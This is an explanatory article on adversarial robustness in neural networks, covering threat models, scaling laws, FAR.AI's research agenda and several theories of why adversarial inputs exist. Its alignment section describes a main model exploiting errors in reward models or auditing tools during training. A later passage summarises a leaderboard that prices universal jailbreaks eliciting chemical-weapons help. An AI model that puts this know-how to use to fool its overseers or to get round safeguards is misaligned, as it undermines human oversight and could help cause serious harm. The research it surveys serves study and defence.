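# The science of robustness: what determines how well neural networks withstand adversarial inputs, and how far scale will help

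## What the agenda asks, and the terms it uses

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs while someone is trying to make it fail. Neural networks, the trained models behind image recognition, game-playing programs and chatbots, tend to have little of it. A network can handle ordinary inputs almost perfectly and still fail on an adversarial input, one that someone has chosen or altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a lecture published by FAR.AI, includes a typical case. An image classifier recognises a photograph of a cat, but after someone changes the picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

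The cat picture is harmless, but the same weakness matters more in a spam filter, or in an assistant with access to a user's email and files. Researchers first described adversarial inputs for image classifiers in 2013. In the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave estimated that there were about 10,000 papers on the problem and said it was still unsolved. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California. In 2023 the institute proposed a "science of robustness" to establish what determines how easily a network fails, measure whether larger scale helps, and use the results to predict how vulnerable superhuman systems will be.

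### The terms

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they know, and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for writing one down even where nobody expects a real attacker, because without it either no experiment or almost any experiment could contradict the claim that a model is robust. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) used a simple threat model in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, in which the attacker may add ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of an email but change nothing else, and succeeds if a spam filter then misclassifies it. The added tokens do not stop an email from being spam, so the correct label stays the same.

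Robustness results hold only for the threat model they were measured under. If one filter fails on 20% of emails when the attacker can add ten tokens, and another fails on 40% when the attacker can rewrite the whole text, we can't tell from those figures which filter is stronger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against this kind of comparison.

For images, the threat model usually contains a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Colour values in a digital image typically run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. In symbols, the original image x and the altered image x′ must satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, which is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm. Some studies instead bound the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of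 the squared changes. A budget means little unless its norm is stated, because the same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 picture by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm and 7 in the ℓ2 norm.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model handles correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), in which Gleave made the case for the agenda, reports both for DiffPure, then a leading defence for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 74% and a robust accuracy of 43% at a budget of 4/255. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Of every 100 photographs, DiffPure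 classified 74 correctly before the attack, and the attack caused errors on 31 of those 74, a success rate of 42%.

Robust accuracy measured with known attacks is an upper limit on the true value, because those attacks may miss inputs that would fool the model. If a better attack broke ten more of the 100 photographs, the figure would drop from 43% to 33% with no change in the model. Researchers therefore give weight to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

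In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. An attacker can run the ten-token attack on spam filters with either kind of access. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings, and a black-box attacker can try random ones until the query limit is reached. A white-box attacker can use the weights to compute which replacements look most promising, test a shortlist and keep the best, as the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack does. White-box access is the most common assumption in the field. It permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, and a defence that depends on secrecy is at risk once the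 secret is out. Usage varies, and Gleave's 2023 paper calls query access "gray box" and keeps "black box" for an attacker with only general knowledge of the system.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or computation. Many have the form error = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of weights and a and b are constants fitted to measurements. If a model with 100 million weights errs on 20% of inputs and one with 1 billion errs on 10%, then b is about 0.3, and the formula predicts 5% at 10 billion. Real fits use many more than two models. Such formulas became central to AI after 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that size, data and computation accurately predict the performance of language models. Howe and colleagues caution against assuming the same for robustness, since some abilities get worse with size. Larger models, for instance, gave wrong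 answers more often on questions about common misconceptions.

### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Studies use the word "robustness" for two different properties. Average-case robustness is how often a model is right across conditions that arise without an opponent, such as random noise or data unlike its training data. Worst-case robustness is whether a model withstands every change an attacker is permitted to make. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "robustness" to cover extreme, unusual and adversarial events together. An AIhub article on the same problems (2021) illustrates the unusual events with a foggy road and an ambulance in front of a green light, both of which test average-case robustness.

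A classifier can be far more accurate under random noise than under attack. Suppose that one in a million of the permitted changes to a picture fools it. The classifier gets that picture right 99.9999% of the time when the change is picked at random, but gets it wrong every time against an attacker who can find such a change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured the difference on handwritten digits. A simple classifier trained to distinguish 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that did the most damage, it misclassified 99%. They also tested a neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits when trained without any protection. Training on digits with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of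 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated against that same model, reduced the error to 17.9%.

Random changes to many pixels largely cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the output the same way. A model that copes well with blur, fog or unfamiliar photographs may therefore still be easy to attack, and results for those conditions alone don't show whether it is. The 17.9% is a lower limit on the true error, because the researchers tested with the same quick attack they had used in training.

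### What FAR.AI proposed in 2023

FAR.AI's *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (November 2023) introduces the programme with a comparison to civil engineering. Before building a bridge, engineers estimate how much stress each component must withstand, add a safety margin and choose parts to match. As a result, bridges rarely fall down, and nobody overbuilds them at great expense. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, although by 2023 training a large general-purpose model already cost about as much as building a bridge. They train a model and then run many tests on it, an approach FAR.AI calls "guess-and-check", and the tests offer little guidance on how to build a better one.

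FAR.AI wanted to supply the missing calculation. Its most specific aim was to predict, for a given task and training set-up, how many FLOPs (elementary arithmetic operations) it takes to find an input that the model gets wrong. If the answer for a spam filter were 10¹⁸, a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to find an email that the filter misclassifies. The filter's owner would then know before release that anyone with such a processor could fool it. The owner could also work out how much adversarial training would raise the required FLOPs to an acceptable level.

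The comparison with bridges is limited because an attacker, unlike wind or traffic, searches for the weakest point. A load in tonnes is enough to rate a bridge, but a model's rating has to include how much effort the attacker puts in, measured by the amount of computation used.

Gleave, Niki Howe and others used scaling laws to study robustness. They began with language models that they fine-tuned (trained further) to classify strings from simple artificial languages, using different amounts of adversarial training. They hoped to measure how much more a large model gains than a small one from each attacked example, and to find out whether the gap between capability and robustness would close, stay the same or widen. They also planned to judge new defences by the whole scaling curve, since a method that helps at one model size may not help at the next. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory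 (LLNL) in the United States describes a similar use for its own robustness scaling laws, saying that researchers can first specify requirements such as model size, data and computation, and then build a model that meets them.

Howe and colleagues later asked what would happen in a "status quo development scenario", in which developers keep enlarging their models and add some safety training before release, with no breakthrough in robustness. If scale alone removes a weakness under those conditions, safety researchers can focus on the weaknesses that remain, which need new methods. In separate work, FAR.AI also studied Go programs that play at a superhuman level but still lose to an opponent trained to exploit them.

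### Why robustness matters for alignment

The agenda was motivated by AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* starts from the observation that most alignment proposals use some models to help align another. The main model acts in the world, for example by answering users, while helper models score its outputs during training or inspect it afterwards.

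Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, shows how this can go wrong. People compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then adjust the main model to raise the scores it gets from the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives a good answer 8 out of 10 and mistakenly gives some piece of nonsense 9.5. Training then pushes the main model towards the nonsense. In effect, the algorithm that adjusts the main model's weights can act as the adversary, searching for adversarial inputs to the reward model whether or not the main model intends to deceive. Gleave notes that reward models for language do give high scores to gibberish, and that developers compensate with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

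Howe and colleagues restate the argument with a "student" model that learns to do what a "teacher" model literally rewards, even if that differs from what was intended. They consider this more dangerous when people cannot easily check the output, as with a subtle security flaw in generated code. The essay *Robustness to Scale* adds that if one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for faults in them, enlarging only the first part may produce plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

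The danger differs between schemes, and Gleave rated five by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Ability depends on how much computation is available to find an exploit and how much information the main model has about the helper. Incentive is strongest where the helper's output is the training signal.

| Scheme | Part played by the helper | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
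|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Scores the main model's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Helps people judge work that is hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Little: the main model learns to match human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
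| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | A model that imitates people gains ability by putting questions to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Checks the main model without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, as the paper says, and no experiment supports them. Imitation learning looks fairly safe because the main model has no incentive to fool anyone, but it also stops at roughly human ability. In iterated distillation and amplification, the model has good information about its own weak points, which accounts for the high ability rating, but it also has an incentive to avoid questions that would make it fail. An auditing tool gives the main model no training signal. There is still some pressure to evade the tool if a laboratory responds to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying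 again, because each new attempt is another chance to get past it. A scaling law could replace some of this guesswork, since the ability ratings depend partly on how much computation it takes to find a helper's errors.

A serious objection to the argument is that developers can keep collecting human judgements while the main model trains. When the main model's outputs exploit an error in the reward model, people see the result and correct it. The reward model then has to be reliable only for the outputs that the main model currently produces, and poor robustness means paying for more human judgements. Gleave accepts that such corrections help, but they may come too slowly, and people may not recognise the errors at all once the work exceeds their own skill. The cost may stay modest if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but it may not if people must point out nearly every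 error.

The paper also considered "fault tolerant" alignment, meaning schemes that still work when some of their models have exploitable weaknesses. Gleave was more enthusiastic about this than about making models robust, and gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transformed society. One suggestion was to keep helpers separate from the main model except where training needs them, and to use several different kinds so that at least one might flag a problem. Another was to periodically return the main model to an earlier saved version and repeat the training with the corrected overseer. The overseer could then fail once on a given trick, as long as it did not fail on the same trick again.

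Gleave would count the robustness problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick them into, say, giving away 10% more in a trade. Ordinary robust accuracy measures do not reflect this distinction because they count harmless and disastrous mistakes equally.

### The agenda since 2023

The search for scaling laws led to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the first large public study of how the robustness of language models changes with scale. FAR.AI's wider programme has since moved towards testing commercial systems. *From Discovery to Deployment*, an account of its work around the end of 2025, emphasises red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and scalable oversight, which continues the concern with helpers. Its website now calls the institute "an AI security research and adoption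 non-profit". Besides research, it tests models before release, advises governments and publishes safety rankings.

One of those rankings measures robustness in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four leading models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. This is a reusable method that obtains harmful help on more than three quarters of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The lowest estimate was $58, for a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field. The highest were more than $14,000, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

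This is similar to the 2023 aim of stating how much it takes to make a model fail. But FAR.AI obtains the figure by attacking finished models, so its method is still guess-and-check, though with a common measure. The figure also covers only the attacks in FAR.AI's toolkit, and a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal may need less.

Gleave's expectations have also shifted. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the FAR.AI head recalled expecting attackers to win for most of a decade of work on robustness, but now thought defenders had the advantage on one problem. That problem is stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many exchanges. To get such help, an attacker must keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. A reward model in training has no such protection unless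 developers add it, and each undeserved high score pushes the main model a little further in the wrong direction.

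## Why trained networks have adversarial inputs

Knowing why adversarial inputs exist makes it easier to predict how much effort an attack will take. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have a different design and learned from different pictures, and they often give it the same wrong label. This is hard to reconcile with researchers' first suspicion, which was that deep networks were too irregular and behaved erratically wherever they had no training examples. Erratic behaviour should vary from network to network. Experiments now support five other explanations, which lead to different expectations about larger networks.

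### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have adversarial inputs because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε, the most damaging attack raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score the same way. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score moves by ε × m × n.

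Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. At a budget of 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by about 96m. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 1.7m if the weights are of similar size. The aligned change moves the score about 55 times as far, although it changes no colour value by more than about 3% of its range.

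Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but their usual building blocks behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear around each image. They computed how a small change in each pixel value would affect the network's error, then moved every value by ε in the direction that would increase the error. This single step, the fast gradient sign method, made a network misclassify 87% of images from a rescaled version of CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong answers.

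Linearity may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task may end up with similar weights, so a change aligned with one is roughly aligned with another. To test this, researchers attacked a deep network trained on handwritten digits and gave the altered images to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The agreement was only 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that is confident only near typical examples. That model still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Every deep model of this kind that the researchers tried and that was non-linear enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly.

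Later evidence contradicts the strict version of the theory. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a great number of small regions of input space, and their slope changes only at the boundaries. If linearity alone explained the attack, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. This doesn't rule out a looser version of the theory, because the slope may change only slightly at each boundary, so the small effects can still add up.

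The product ε × m × n includes the number of inputs but not the number of layers or weights, so enlarging a network that takes the same pictures should not automatically make it more robust. A large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, which a linear model can't do, but ordinary training does not push it toward such a function.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

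Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial inputs arise from the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help identify the class, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

They define these terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robust is called fragile.

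A classifier may rely on a feature that small changes can reverse because the feature improves its accuracy. Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats by two independent measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. Fur texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both measurements follow bell curves, texture alone gives the right answer 98% of the time and ear shape alone 84%. The most accurate rule multiplies each measurement by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which is 1 for ears and 40 for texture, then adds the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive. A typical dog scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the texture value by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, so the classifier labels the dog a cat. The same change to the ear value would leave the score at 4.8. Ignoring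 texture would prevent the attack, but accuracy would drop from about 99% to 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a general model of this kind, adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive in the fragile directions. They also noted that robustness doesn't always have to reduce accuracy. Some of these problems have a rule that is both perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

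In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to the new class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The same experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

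A stricter version gave every image in a class the same new label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats, and would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The trained networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so the slight alterations to the images must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

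The researchers also tried the reverse, building training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used a standard network's features instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the data.

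Several replies narrowed the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This objection applies less to the version with fixed replacements, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial inputs that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed that fragile patterns are enough to keep networks vulnerable, and had allowed for other causes.

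*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to use them to learn good general-purpose representations, not just to pass the classification test that produced them.

If fragile patterns are the main cause, scale alone should do little to improve robustness, because training for accuracy still rewards a larger network for using them, and the larger network may detect more of them. But the effect could depend on the network's design. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that some patterns might be learnable only by certain kinds of network.

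### Errors close to almost every point

A network can also be almost perfectly accurate and still have an error near every input, simply because the input has many dimensions. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) with artificial data. Each data point lay on one of two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere. As Zack M. Davis recounts in his LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), they used a million points to train a network whose decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet along most of its axes the ellipsoid lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network had to misclassify some points on the spheres.

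The test points did not reveal these errors because the network's weights average out over a random point's coordinates. Suppose that the network computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates and answers "outer" when the sum exceeds 1. Half of the weights are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all the coordinates, so its sum is close to the average weight, 0.8. On the outer sphere, the sum is about 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35. The network classifies both points correctly. But a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along an axis with weight 1.2 has a sum of 1.2, so the network wrongly answers "outer". In 500 dimensions, the sum for a random point on the inner sphere would have to be about eight standard deviations above its average to cause an error, but an attacker can deliberately choose a point along one of the axes with weight 1.2.

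The distance to the nearest error is also short. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose a network errs on one point in a million, and these points form a single cap at one end of the sphere. The cap then begins about 4.75 standard deviations from the middle. In 500 dimensions, that is 4.75/√500, or about 0.21, from a typical point. A cap is the best case for the network, since errors in any other shape would be closer on average. The other sphere is 0.3 away, so a typical point is nearer to an error than to the other class.

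Reducing the error rate a thousandfold, to one in a billion, increases the distance only from 0.21 to 0.27. If real images behaved like this, a larger network that made fewer mistakes would be only slightly harder to attack.

Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, however. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that images of each class are too tightly clustered for such proofs to apply. It still found that as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the typical change per pixel needed to fool a network fell about fourfold in one collection of images and by a factor of 2.4 in another. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the linear theory would have predicted a 39-fold fall if the average weight had stayed the same. Because the change was spread over more pixels, the total change, measured in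 the ℓ2 norm, grew by factors of about 1.6 and 2.6. Whether higher resolution makes a network easier to attack therefore depends on how the threat model measures the change.

### How widely a network's confident answers spread

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the dimension of a set that depends on the network: all the possible images that the network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any noise that the network classifies as a cat with that much confidence.

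To sample the set, they started from an image of random noise and changed it step by step until the probability of "cat" passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. Their main measure was the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. The ratio differs from the set's strict dimension, which equals the input's for any ordinary network because a confident answer survives a tiny change to any pixel.

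| Network | Input values | Participation ratio of confident inputs | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

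The standard CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for this network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, gives each pair a similarity score. An ordinary cat photograph with a vague description scores about 0.3, and the researchers required at least 0.6. The set of images that met this threshold had about the same dimension for a nonsense string of letters as for real descriptions.

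Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs exist because the set for "cat" fills so much of image space that every picture of a dog is close to it. They illustrate this with a toy model, in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R, the effective radius, is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The paper's appendix defines it the same way as the main text. With D = 3,072 and semi-axes drawn evenly from between 6 and 30, the paper gives a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 at full dimension.

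The formula doesn't reproduce the second figure, 50. These semi-axes give R ≈ 19.3, while √(3072/6) ≈ 22.6, so at full dimension the formula gives a squared distance of 3.3², or about 11. The approximation is rough because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores how far a random point sticks out along the short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the paper's figure is sound. With either method, the distance shrinks sharply as the dimension rises. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 on every value allows at most 1.7 in the ℓ2 norm, so the toy model doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

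The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70% at 8/255. The more robust a network was, the lower its dimension tended to be, and the further its confident set lay from random images. Tests on ImageNet showed the same trend. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples for every class looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratio for "deer" was 80, and the sample was recognisably a deer.

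The sampling method limits what these results prove. A million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's samples. Those samples start as noise and need only tiny changes before the network is confident, so they vary in about as many directions as noise does. The dimension and the distance therefore measure much the same thing. The robust networks also came largely from adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy even if lower dimension does not itself improve robustness. Testing whether it does would require reducing the dimension by other means and measuring robustness.

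This explanation doesn't directly predict how network size affects robustness. A larger network should be more robust only if its confident sets shrink. CLIP was trained on a massive dataset, but its confident sets were still almost as large as those of the standard networks.

### Features that share neurons

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons in a layer. They can do so by giving each concept, or feature, its own direction in the space of the layer's values and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The reading for a feature j is then its true strength plus interference from the others:

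reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between two directions of length 1. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small. But suppose "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. If an attacker raises the strength of all 50 by 0.2, the reading for "dog" goes up by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if a dog had appeared.

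In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data, so the researchers could control the overlap between features by varying their rarity. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced the overlap.

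In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of the relationship, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, tools that break a layer's values down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust networks more accurately than those of less robust ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that features overlap less in robust networks. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351.

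Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict attacks. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, while forcing that evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks they found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data had forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, but only 5% of the time when the data did not determine the arrangement.

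The link between superposition and adversarial inputs is weaker in more realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps in that layer to predict which other classes an attack would push up or down. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Without the narrow layer, it was 0.14 with the mildest weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay squeezed the information into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial inputs but may not be necessary, and that it may matter most when a network is short of capacity.

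A larger network has more capacity, so its features could overlap less, unless it uses that capacity to store more of them. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial inputs, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful. Gorton and Lewis's small networks may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in large ones.

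### Human-like representations

The recognisable deer suggests that robust networks may see more as people do. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel looked for a link between robustness and human-like vision in 144 image models. They took each model's scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing models with biological vision. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its behaviour with people's, and others measure accuracy on difficult or distorted images. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

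Average scores predicted little. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average explained.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the largest budget, robust accuracy was higher in models whose responses to textures were more like those of V2, an area of the visual cortex, and in models that classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues describe these benchmarks as strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations ends at 0.4 in each direction, and a correlation of 0.4 explains only about 16% of the variation.

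The attacks were also very weak, with the largest budget an eighth of the usual 8/255. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets so that the models' scores would differ instead of all being close to zero. The results may not hold for stronger attacks, since the averages lost most of their predictive value between the smallest budget and the largest. The sample also included adversarially trained models, which may account for part of the link with shape and texture. A model can be like people in many ways and still be easy to attack, so making models more human-like in general is unlikely to be enough to make them robust.

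### Which explanations fit together

Most of the explanations concern different parts of the same failure. A network learns fragile patterns from its data and might store them in superposition. An attacker can trigger those patterns with small changes that add up. High-dimensional geometry helps explain why a network with excellent test results can still have adversarial inputs. A confident set that spreads through most of image space could be the result of these factors as easily as the cause.

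These explanations conflict when anyone presents one of them as complete. The number of input values can't explain why some networks are more robust than others, because all 18 CIFAR-10 networks take 3,072 values and their robust accuracies range from 0% to above 70%. Fragile patterns can't explain Nakkiran's adversarial inputs, from which other networks learned nothing. Stevinson and colleagues also dispute that a pattern is fragile in itself, because they think the same pattern can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

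The participation ratio of a network's confident inputs is the best predictor of robust accuracy among the quantities measured in these studies. It tracked robust accuracy across the whole range of CIFAR-10 networks and on ImageNet. None of the Brain-Score averages explained as much as a fifth of the variation. The overlap between features has predicted the pattern of attacks on real classifiers, but there has been no comparable test of whether it predicts how often they succeed. This ranking is tentative because Salvatore and colleagues report no correlation coefficient and don't compare the participation ratio with other measures on the same networks.

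The participation ratio is also of limited use for forecasting, because measuring it requires a trained network and many samples, and by then developers could test the network's robustness directly by attacking it. A forecast has to start from what developers know before training, such as the amount of data and the number of parameters. One theorem relates these two quantities to how smooth a network can be.

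## How much data and model capacity robustness requires in theory

The law of robustness is a theorem that sets a minimum number of parameters for fitting training data with a smooth function. A separate theorem sets a minimum number of training examples. Both are lower limits, so a network can satisfy them and still be easy to attack. For some tasks, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, and for others, such a classifier exists but no practical algorithm can find it.

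### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ, an unknown list of d numbers, is the centre of the first class, and −θ is the centre of the second. The list g is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets how much the classes overlap. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

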